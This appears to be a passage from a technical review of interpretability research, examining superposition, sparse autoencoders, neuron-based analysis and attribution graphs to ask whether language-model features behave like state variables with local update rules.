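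### The toy models of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration that training can produce superposition. Their network compressed n feature values x into a vector with fewer dimensions and then tried to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Without the ReLU, the network stored only the most important features, one per dimension. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were often nonzero, but stored more features than it had dimensions when they were rarely nonzero.

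The smallest case has two features in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for on/off features that are each on with probability p. The stored number is f_1 − f_2. Applying a ReLU to this number recovers the first feature, and applying it to the number's negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are on, which happens with probability p². The total squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing one feature and always reading the other as off. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. But a linear reader can explain at most half of either feature's variance.

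Elhage and colleagues found that features switched abruptly between having no direction, sharing dimensions and having a dimension to themselves. Features that shared dimensions often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs in one dimension, triangles or pentagons in two, and tetrahedra in three. Different shapes could occupy perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered with only a few others. This is encouraging for local rules, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their toy model. The features in most of their data were also independent, unlike those in language.

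### Computing with superposed variables

A state variable also needs an update rule, and computing variables in superposition is harder than storing them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a network layer much like a factored transition system, with each new feature depending on a subset of the previous layer's features. The layer computes in superposition if it has fewer neurons than new features.

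*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes the AND of every pair of on/off features. The direct method uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. In the paper's method, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are on. To read the AND of a particular pair, the next layer averages the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes trigger these neurons too, but this is rare when few features are on, and averaging reduces the error.

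For a fixed number of active features, a single layer needs about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if its inputs are already in superposition. Hänni and colleagues' construction needs a larger width, m^(2/3), for a long series of computations, and this is the figure in their abstract. Errors could otherwise grow exponentially from layer to layer, so the construction alternates the AND layers with layers that clean up the noise. These results describe how the width grows with m rather than practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that one of the ignored factors, the eighth power of the logarithm of m, is about 25 billion for a million features.

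Shi and colleagues also describe a limit that Adler and Shavit proved in 2024. For a network to compute any chosen list of N pairwise ANDs in any chosen order, its weights must encode the choice, which takes about N·log N bits. A network of width d with a fixed number of layers has on the order of d² weights, so N can grow no faster than about d²/log d. A square layer of width 4,096 has about 17 million weights, so with one usable bit per weight it could specify on the order of a million arbitrary ANDs. A regular collection such as "all pairs" takes far fewer bits to specify, so the result of Hänni and colleagues does not contradict this limit.

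A vector can store exponentially many sparse features, but if each needs its own unrelated update rule, the weights limit their number to roughly the square of the width. This limit is more informative for a factored description than the number of directions that fit in a vector. Adler and Shavit's own construction nearly reaches the limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes their result to thresholding after every stage, whereas Hänni and colleagues work with approximate values. Shi and colleagues answer such explanations by arguing that a threshold would also make the approximate readings exact, and that the two results concern different tasks.

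Li and colleagues give much more precise figures for a related problem. They store m features along random directions and give each AND its own output neuron, so they count only the dimensions of the stored vector. When k grows much more slowly than m, reading all the pairwise ANDs takes between 2 and 16 times k·log m dimensions, depending on how the thresholds are set and on whether the average number of errors must go to zero or only the probability of any error. Their formulas hold in the limit of many active features, but for k = 10 they suggest roughly 1,000 to 1,500 dimensions for 1,000 features, so superposition again saves nothing. For a million features they suggest roughly 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, which is a large saving.

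### Whether training finds these solutions

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. Shi and colleagues recount an early experiment in which a network with 50 neurons seemed to compute a simple function of 100 features. Later researchers found that the network's advantage came from an accidental mixing of the features in the training target, and that it disappeared when they removed the mixing.

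*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a more convincing case. With ordinary squared error, the network handled only half of the 100 features. With the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, it learned all of them about equally well. The best baseline without superposition had a loss about 26 times as high. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features, much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Whether this network computes in superposition therefore depends on the training objective, and language models are trained on a different objective from either of these.

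Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide random layer makes every pairwise AND readable. A probe can therefore find "French and about cooking" in a language model even if the model never uses that combination. Counting every readable property as a state variable would greatly overestimate the size of the state.

A state vector can hold fewer features when it must also remember past inputs. Shi and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that had to repeat each input after a delay, so their state had to record both which features had occurred and how long ago. The best networks with a two-dimensional state kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and only one with longer delays. A transformer avoids much of this problem because it keeps a separate vector for every earlier position.

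### What overlap means

Elhage and colleagues describe overlap as a result of packing many features into one vector, and a large enough network would give every feature its own perpendicular direction. Shai and colleagues argue instead that directions within one factor's subspace overlap because they represent similar predictions. They say this contradicts the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that all concepts would be perpendicular if there were enough room.

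In the toy model, three features can form a triangle in a plane, with their directions 120° apart. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the vector is the same as when none is active, so information is lost. The beliefs about a Mess3 factor also form a triangle in a plane, but its center represents the belief that all three hidden states are equally likely. No information is lost here because these beliefs vary in only two dimensions.

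Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, take a position between these two. They trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Interference can help because words are correlated. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so a network that gives the two words overlapping directions can use one to help reconstruct the other. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and words with related meanings formed clusters.

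Some of this structure did depend on having too few dimensions. The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues penalized large weights. In a simpler test with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, the features' directions lay on a circle with fewer than 6 dimensions, formed opposite pairs with 6 to 10, and became perpendicular with 12.

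These findings are compatible with those of Shai and colleagues. "December" and "Christmas" are correlated but can each occur alone, so a network with more dimensions can store what distinguishes them. The three probabilities in a Mess3 belief cannot vary separately, however many dimensions the network has. Overlap is therefore better evidence of a single variable with several values if it persists in a wider network than if it disappears.

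*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference, which comes from packing, from structural interference, which reflects relations in the data. It warns that treating the directions in a structured group as independent loses information. An analyst who found five directions arranged in a pentagon could record five on/off variables when the network has one variable with five values. The analyst would then have to write five update rules, each depending on the other four variables.

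## Whether dictionary-learned features are the state variables

In a toy model whose features form a pentagon, the analyst knows how many variables went into the data. Nobody knows this for a language model, so researchers use dictionary learning to find candidate variables. The learned features are the state variables only if the dictionary's training objective happens to lead to them.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimizes

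Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, approximate an activation vector x by the sum

x̂ = b + f_1d_1 + ... + f_nd_n

The d_i are the directions in the dictionary, each of length 1, b is a fixed offset, and f_i is the activation of feature i. An encoder computes every activation in one step:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

Training chooses the reading direction w_i and the number c_i, and the ReLU prevents activations from being negative. For each vector, training tries to minimize

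‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + ... + f_n)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by the constant λ. Many later dictionaries replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features.

This objective scores each vector separately, so the order of the vectors in the training corpus doesn't affect which dictionary is best. The objective also doesn't depend on what the network later does with x. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it let them use a feature's effects on the output to check its interpretation. Training a sparse autoencoder therefore favors features that describe single vectors accurately with few active at a time, whether or not those features update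 separately.

For features to serve as state variables, they would have to meet three further conditions:

- Grouping: features that exclude each other count as values of one variable.
- Local updating: the next value of that variable follows from the input and a few other variables.
- Causal role: changing the variable changes the model's later behavior in the way its interpretation predicts.

### Values instead of variables

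A passage of text can be in the first, second or third person. If a model stores these as three directions, a sparse autoencoder can represent each passage with one active feature out of three. Like the directions of the pentagon, these features are values of a single variable, "person". Treating them as three on/off variables, each with an update rule that depends on all three, would take 3 × 8 = 24 table rows for each input symbol, while the single variable takes 3.

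A dictionary may learn only one feature for a variable with two values. Suppose the model stores the values as v and −v, where v has length 1, and the first value occurs with probability p. If the offset b is zero, the dictionary needs two features, because activations cannot be negative, and the average activity is 1. If the offset is −v, a single feature with activation 2 can represent the first value, and the average activity is 2p. When p is below 1/2, training favors the single feature because its average activity is lower. The dictionary therefore tends to have a feature for a rare property, such as "this text is in French", but not for its absence.

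The penalty can even favor a list of joint states over separate variables. Suppose the model stores the four colors and four shapes from Thorpe's example along eight perpendicular directions. A dictionary with one feature per color and one per shape reconstructs every object exactly, using two active features with a total activation of 2. A dictionary with one feature per combination is equally exact but uses one active feature, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder with room for 16 features therefore gets a lower loss by listing the combinations, even though color and shape are independent. State explosion limits this effect, because with many variables a dictionary has room for only the most common combinations.

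### Circles and other shapes

Some variables can't be represented along a single direction. Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. They called a feature with several dimensions reducible if a change of coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. In this report's terms, independent parts would be two variables, and parts that never occur together would be two values of one variable. The circle of days can't be split in either way, because its two coordinates depend on each other and are both nonzero for most days.

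Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curved shapes for ages, temperatures, colors and years in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The model also uses these shapes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average activation for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the output tokens changed smoothly.

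They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same layer. Each feature mostly responded to one stretch of the shape, such as a single day, and the stretches overlapped. Reconstructing a shape well took many more features than it has dimensions. Ideally, a small fixed set of features would span the plane or space that contains the shape, with all of them active at every point on the shape.

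Years are an exception to the pattern of one feature per value. Most of the autoencoders had features for the last digit of the year, which became active every ten years, and other features for the decade. This is close to a product of two variables, like the month and day number in a calendar date. A dictionary can therefore split a variable into useful parts, although the objective doesn't guarantee it.

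### Beliefs as mixtures

A belief about three hidden states is harder still, because it is rarely at a corner of its triangle. Let v_1, v_2 and v_3 be the directions from the triangle's center to its corners. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the vector is 0.6v_1 + 0.3v_2 + 0.1v_3. The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.1 from each coefficient gives the same vector with less total activation. The corner features then have activations 0.5, 0.2 and 0, none of which equals the corresponding probability. At most points in the triangle, two of the three features are active, whereas dictionary learning relies on most features usually being off.

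More features would reduce the penalty further. For a belief split equally between the first two states, their corner features each have activation 0.5, for a total of 1. A feature whose direction points halfway between the two corners reproduces the same vector with an activation of 0.5. The dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore adds directions for intermediate beliefs, and many features end up representing a single two-dimensional variable. Bhalla and colleagues call this "tiling".

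Pretrained models represent such beliefs in at least one artificial setting. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, linear probes recovered them from Qwen3.5-9B when the prompt was just a sequence generated by a hidden Markov model. For every process except Mess3, the activations predicted the beliefs more accurately than the true next-token probabilities did.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* tries to reconstruct a model's beliefs about ordinary text from dictionary features. The method groups features whose directions lie near a common low-dimensional subspace, then fits a triangle or a similar shape with more corners to their combined activity. In a small transformer trained on a process with five independent parts and 432 tokens, it found all five parts without labels (mean R² of 0.61). In Gemma-2-9B, it produced 13 candidate groups.

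A set of tiles can fill a triangle by accident, without the model storing a mixture. The paper therefore tests whether position in the triangle predicts the next token better than the best single feature in the group does, as it should if the model stores a mixture. Position did better for 5 of the 13 groups, on points near the corners or in the interior, and for none of three groups of randomly chosen features.

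In the best candidate, even the variable "person" took six features instead of three. They lay around the three corners of a triangle, for the third, first and second person. Pushing activations toward a corner scored 0.42 for changing the generated text as intended, slightly above the 0.36 for the best random group. The second-person corner was hard to recognize even in text the method assigned to it. Position in the triangle also gave better predictions only near the corners, so the group may not store the intermediate beliefs that would distinguish it most clearly from a list of three values.

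### Dictionary size, absorption and repeated runs

The list of features also depends on the dictionary size the analyst chooses. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three, each covering some of the base64 text. They call this feature splitting. The dictionary does not mark which features belong together, so it does not show whether the three are finer values of one variable, which would make the splitting harmless. Splitting also does not have to stop at any particular dictionary size.

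Absorption is less obvious. Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 with features for the first letters of words. A feature can respond to almost every word that starts with S but not to "short", because the feature for the word "short" represents that part of the vector instead. The arithmetic is the same as for the colored shapes. If "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, two active features give a penalty of 2, and one feature along their sum gives a penalty of 1.41. The dictionary already has a feature for "short", so tilting its direction adds no entries.

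Absorption is a worse problem for a state variable than splitting, because the "starts with S" feature is off on "short" even though the property holds. An update rule that uses this feature would need an exception for "short" and for every other word whose own feature has absorbed part of the property.

Two training runs on the same vectors can also produce different dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues explain that many sets of tiles cover a curve equally well, so the starting weights may determine which set a run finds. On this account, the features can differ between runs even when the variable is stable. The account also explains why changing one feature often has little effect or a strange one, since the change moves the activation off the curve instead of along it.

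If the tiles are the problem, researchers can try to regroup them after training. Bhalla and colleagues write s_i = 1 when feature i is active and s_i = −1 when it is not, and fit the model

P(s) ∝ exp(sum over i < j of J_ij s_i s_j + sum over i of h_i s_i)

The numbers h_i account for how often each feature is active, so the numbers J_ij describe the direct links between pairs. A strongly negative J_ij means that two features exclude each other, as values of one variable do. A positive J_ij suggests that they jointly span a subspace. Grouping features by these links in Llama-3.1-8B recovered temperature, color and political bias, and also revealed a variable for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Comparing the features' directions did not recover the groups. Bhalla and colleagues still consider regrouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the links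 less clear.

### Tests against known structure

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) uses languages with exact grammars, where the right variables are known. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, such as "plus 3 5". A machine that generates them needs a counter for the number of expressions still missing. This counter is a state variable with a simple local update rule. It starts at 1, and each digit lowers it by 1. An operator with one argument leaves it unchanged, an operator with two arguments raises it by 1, and an operator with three raises it by 2.

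Menon and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on the language, and over 99% of the expressions it generated were valid. A sparse autoencoder on the output of its first layer had a feature that was active exactly when one expression was missing, which is one value of the counter. To test whether the feature had a causal role, they gave the model unfinished expressions and fixed the feature at its largest value, at zero and at the negative of its largest value. Four of these expressions needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts, and the model added exactly that many in every condition. In a small fragment of English, a feature for adjectives had no effect either.

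The failure is stronger evidence against the feature than against the model having a counter. The model clearly tracks how many expressions are missing, but it may read the number from other features or from directions the autoencoder represents poorly. The results also depended heavily on technical choices. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the model still wrote valid arithmetic expressions 99.9% of the time with one way of scaling the data and never with another.

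Menon and colleagues then added a causal term to the training objective. Let l_1 and l_2 be the lists of feature activations for two similar tokens, and let g be the rest of the computation, from those activations to the output. The new term is the squared distance between

g(tl_1 + (1 − t)l_2) and tg(l_1) + (1 − t)g(l_2)

for a random t between 0 and 1. It is small when a partial change in the features produces the corresponding partial change in the output. In the English fragment, this produced features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the next word as expected, although large changes made the sentences ungrammatical.

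The modified training produced no such features for the arithmetic language or for a language of nested brackets. The term favors features with a nearly linear effect on the output, but a counter affects the output through attention, which is far from linear. So the training helped with properties of the current word but failed on the counters, the variables that carry information from one token to the next.

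Board games offer a larger known state. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. They measured how well the features recovered the board with two scores. For coverage, they found the single feature that best matched each property of the board, such as "a knight on f3", and averaged the quality of the matches. For board reconstruction, they filled in the board using together only the features that almost never gave a false alarm for some property. Probes trained with the correct boards as labels did better than the dictionaries on both scores.

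Several features that each detect the knight in only some positions can together score well on reconstruction, but none of them would score well on coverage. A dictionary may therefore preserve the board while splitting each square's state across features that nobody would choose as variables. Even a feature that matched perfectly would represent only one value of one square. An Othello square has three possible values (empty or either of two colors), so someone still has to combine the features for those values into a single variable.

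### Dictionaries whose units are subspaces

Rather than regroup directions afterward, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the groups into the dictionary. Its units are blocks of b directions each, and the approximation becomes

x̂ = z_1D_1 + ... + z_GD_G

where D_g holds the directions of block g and z_g is a list of b coordinates. In two of their three versions, only the k blocks with the longest z_g stay active. The length of z_g shows how strongly a concept is present, and its coordinates show where on the concept's circle or surface the activation lies. Inside an active block, all the coordinates can vary freely, so a belief triangle or the circle of days fits in one unit.

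Grouping directions into blocks also shortens the description. If 10 of 1,000 three-direction blocks are active, specifying which ones takes about 78 bits. In an ordinary dictionary with the same 3,000 directions, specifying which 30 are active takes about 239 bits. Both descriptions must also give 30 coordinates.

One test used artificial vectors, each made by adding points from known shapes such as lines, circles and spheres. Single blocks explained 93 to 97% of the variance of the shape they matched, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder explained about 53%. A method that treats each vector as coming from one of several subspaces explained 38%, and changing it to add the subspaces raised this to 88%. The last comparison parallels the choice between one list of states and a product of several small variables, because the vectors combined several independent parts.

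Fel and colleagues' tests on trained networks all used image models. In DINOv3, they allowed each block up to 16 dimensions, and the blocks used about three on average. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, a single block covered curves at every angle, whereas researchers had previously found separate neurons and features for different angles.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) found that blocks reduce splitting but do not eliminate it. The experiment used 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved, with four active at a time. Blocks recovered them with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single directions and 0.65 for the best method of regrouping directions. When some features tended to occur together, the R² for regrouping fell to 0.59, while the R² for blocks stayed at 0.77.

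Some features still split across two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. The two blocks usually captured perpendicular parts of the same shape. Each feature had its own block in at least one of ten training runs, so the splits came from training, not from the features. Letting overlapping blocks compete for the same feature raised the share of well-recovered curved shapes from 77% to 90%. Blocks of mixed sizes failed under every training scheme that Jerpelea and Ananthram tried, so the analyst still has to choose one size for variables that differ in dimension.

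Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, also partition the activation space, but without a dictionary. They rotate the space and divide it into perpendicular subspaces, choosing the rotation so that activations have close neighbors within each subspace. In GPT-2, the subspaces corresponded well to variables in known circuits. This method is close to a direct search for state variables, but the subspaces' dimensions cannot add up to more than the activation vector's, so it allows far fewer variables than superposition would.

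Blocks and subspaces address the grouping condition. Their objectives still treat each vector alone, so local updating remains untested.

### What a feature reads and writes

A feature's connections to the model's weights give some evidence about its causal role. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of directions, one that the encoder reads from the residual stream and one that the decoder writes to it. They multiply these directions by the model's weights to see which input tokens activate the feature, which output tokens it promotes, and how it changes the queries and keys of the next attention layer.

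In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, switching off one of these features changed the score of its main token more than switching off a comparable feature that did not promote such a group. These features have the causal role that Menon and colleagues failed to find, at least for the next token.

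The other three quarters may have effects that a list of promoted tokens doesn't show. A feature that changes a key affects how much attention later positions pay to the current one. This effect matters more than the effect on the next token when deciding whether features are state variables, because later steps in a transformer receive the keys and values. A description of the texts where a feature is active doesn't show this effect.

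### The return to neurons

In 2026 several researchers proposed doing without a learned dictionary. A neuron in a transformer's feedforward layer computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. Researchers had largely given up on neurons as units because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues, for example, describe one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

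They also argue that this can happen without superposition. Suppose four equally likely features each predict a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects only the first feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it detects either of the first two, two tokens always remain possible and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so mixing two features gives better predictions than representing one of them cleanly.

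In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata accepts that neurons respond to several things but disputes that the mixtures are arbitrary. In smaller versions of an image model, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. In language models, many apparent mixtures form as a neuron gradually detects more. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of these units have one main job and 7% have two related ones. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on the threshold below which activations are ignored.

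Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they removed a neuron, substituting activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Some neurons, however, remained mixtures.

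A neuron's output may be simpler than the range of contexts that activate it. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2* (2026), they report that the vectors neurons write can steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods.

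Neurons thus have a clearer causal role than many dictionary features, and they do not depend on a dictionary's size or starting weights. But a neuron's activation, like the newest residual vector, affects later steps only through keys and values, so a neuron is more like a term in an update rule than a variable the rule updates. A neuron can also stand for a single value, as the "John" neuron does, with nothing connecting it to the neurons for other names. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) takes a step toward such connections by combining neurons that are active together. The resulting features steered three model families better than sparse autoencoder features did, and related features shared some neurons.

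It is less clear whether neurons make the update rules short. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in their model's selected experts (the parts of a layer that the model chooses for each token), and prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

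But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed grows with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. If neurons are the terms of the update rules, a complete description of one step gets longer as models grow, even if each term is easy to read.

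## How features change from one token to the next

Even a good dictionary of features is only a list of variables. A factored transition system also needs a local update rule for each variable, and the third premise of the argument for factoring is that each rule depends on only a few other variables. To check this, researchers have to trace which features activate which others.

### Small automata made of features

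In their one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues found groups of features that behave like finite automata. One feature makes certain tokens likely, the model emits one of them, and that token activates another feature or the same one again.

The smallest of these automata has a single state. In one example, the base64 feature raises the probability of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which are plausible pieces of base64 text. When the model emits one, the feature is active again at the next position.

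Two features produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. The token "ARRAY" activates a feature for words in capitals, which makes an underscore likely. The underscore activates a second feature, which makes another word in capitals likely, and so on.

The automaton for Chinese is more interesting. Many common characters have a token of their own, but others take two tokens, a prefix and a suffix. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for each of two states:

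- "Between characters" is active after a complete character or a suffix. Another complete character leaves the state unchanged, and a prefix changes it to "inside a character".
- "Inside a character" is active after a prefix. A suffix changes the state back to "between characters".

The first feature treats complete characters and suffixes alike because the same kinds of token can follow both. The smallest automaton for a language merges histories in the same way.

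All these transitions go through the emitted token because a one-layer model has no other way to pass information from one feature to a later one. Its only attention layer comes before the feedforward layer that contains the features, so attention can carry information about earlier tokens but not about earlier features. If someone replaced the underscore after "ARRAY" with a space, the feature that predicted the underscore would have no effect on what came next. The automata therefore describe a loop between the model and its own text. Bricken and colleagues note that the model learned these features because they help predict text that contains these patterns, not so that the features would work together.

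Each automaton also covers only a few features. The HTML automaton has four and leaves out what happens after the model emits "href". In larger dictionaries, feature splitting makes the same automata more complicated.

### Transitions in a deeper transformer

With more layers, a feature can directly affect features at later tokens. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a text introduces "The National Digital Analytics Group" and then opens a bracket with the letter N, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Features at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying D, A and G at the last position, and these make "DAG" more likely.

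The features at the last position read from three separate earlier positions. In an ordinary automaton, anything the past contributes must pass through the latest state. A transformer still has a state in this sense, but it is the whole table of stored keys and values, and a step adds a row without changing the old ones. The update rule for every old variable is therefore "stay the same". The interesting rules are those for the features at the new position t:

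activation of feature i at t = f_i(new token, features in earlier layers at positions 1 to t)

Each feature reads only from earlier layers, so the features form a cascade. The one exception is the emitted token, which feeds the top layer's result back into the bottom layer. Information can pass through only as many steps as there are layers, so the small transformers trained on automata learned shortcuts.

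The possible parents of a new feature are the features that a rule of this kind might read to compute it. If 100 features are active at each of 1,000 positions, there are up to 100,000 possible parents. A local rule has to specify which positions matter as well as which features.

### Models that rewrite a stored state

Recurrent and state-space models are closer to the classical picture, because they keep a state of fixed size and rewrite it at each token. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained dictionaries on this stored state. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet. Each head in such a layer stores a matrix S and updates it by the rule

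S_t = α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The bracket removes some of what the matrix already held under the key k_t (I is the identity matrix). The forget gate α_t then shrinks everything that remains. The last term writes the value v_t under k_t, with strength β_t. At later tokens, the model reads the matrix with a query.

If all the keys were perpendicular, each stored item would have a simple update rule. It would fade, and a new write under the same key would replace it. When keys overlap, writing one item also changes others.

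Each entry in Young's dictionary is a product of two vectors, like the model's own writes, so an entry can take the place of a write. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would instead treat the matrix as one long vector. In the main test, Young removed a write, inserted the active entry at the strength given by the autoencoder, and let the model continue. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, the output was closer to the original than it was when Young only deleted the write. For Mamba-2, which uses a different update rule, the figure was 88.1%.

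Young also derived a formula for how a small added entry changes the score of a possible next token:

change in score ≈ (product of the forget gates since the write) × (match between the entry and the query) × (match between the entry and the token)

The formula works because later writes are the same with and without the added entry, so they cancel when we subtract one run from the other. This leaves only the added entry, which fades with each token. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 37% of it is left after 100 tokens. For the eight entries Young tested, the formula's median R² was 0.98.

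However, doing better than deleting the write is a weak test. In one layer, the median relative entropy between the altered and original outputs was 0.40 with the entry and 1.09 with deletion. In another layer, the medians were 2.07 and 2.82, so most of the damage remained even with the entry. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the entries did better than deletion only 48% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the formula failed both there and on Mamba-2. Fewer than 1% of entries closely matched between training runs.

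These tests also cover only half of an update rule. They show what a write does once it is in the matrix, but not which earlier entries led the model to make it. Each write depends on the vector at the new token, to which lower layers have already added information from the context.

### Counting a feature's parents

To support the third premise, researchers would have to show three things about the features of a model:

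- Each feature has few parents.
- A feature has the same parents in different texts.
- Changing a parent changes the feature as the rule predicts.

The most detailed evidence comes from attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. To build them, Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder. This is a network that imitates a model's feedforward layers using sparse features, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later ones. They then hold the attention pattern fixed, meaning how strongly each position attends to every other. The total input to a feature i becomes a simple sum:

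h_i = sum over s of a_s w_(s→i)

Here a_s is the activation of an earlier feature s, and w_(s→i) is the strength of its connection to feature i on this prompt. Tokens and error terms contribute in the same way. Feature i is active if the sum exceeds a threshold.

In the largest dictionaries, an average of 88 features were active per token in an 18-layer research model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. After Ameisen and colleagues pruned the least influential parts, the graphs often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A graph with 300 nodes and 30,000 connections, for example, has an average of 100 parents per node.

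A rule with 100 parents would be too large to write as a table, since 100 on/off variables have 2^100 combinations. If the rule is a weighted sum with a threshold, it can be written down using only 100 weights and the threshold, but a person would still find it hard to say what it does.

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, counted parents more directly, using neurons instead of learned features. For each neuron, they ranked everything in earlier layers by how much its contribution to the neuron's input varied across texts. They kept the same top-ranked parents for every text and replaced the others with their average values. In most layers, 5% of the possible parents were enough to tell when the neuron was active, with a score above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

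But 5% can be more than 1,000 neurons, since a neuron halfway up the smallest GPT-2 model has about 23,000 possible parents. Fewer matter at any one time, because most neurons are inactive on a given token. When Knittel and Pfister also silenced all but the most active 5% of earlier neurons, the results hardly changed, so perhaps 60 parents matter at once.

They then restricted every neuron in the model at once to a subset of its possible parents. Prediction began to deteriorate faster when each neuron kept around 15% of its possible parents in the two larger GPT-2 models, and 5 to 10% in the two smaller ones. For a neuron halfway up the largest model, 15% is about 29,000 parents. These numbers are upper limits, since a better ranking of parents might find smaller sets. The method takes the output of attention as given, so it does not count parents at earlier positions.

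### What the error terms hide

A transcoder does not reproduce the model exactly. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the features alone gave the same most likely next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts. Attribution graphs make up the difference with error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no parents, so a path can't be traced back past them.

Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels along error-free paths. With 10 million features, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

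*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.90 and 0.62 on Qwen3-8B-Base, with 360 active features per token. The first score means that most single steps are well explained, but the second means that almost 40% of the influence still passes through an error somewhere. The features left 27% of the variation in the feedforward layers' outputs unexplained, and the middle layers were the hardest to reproduce.

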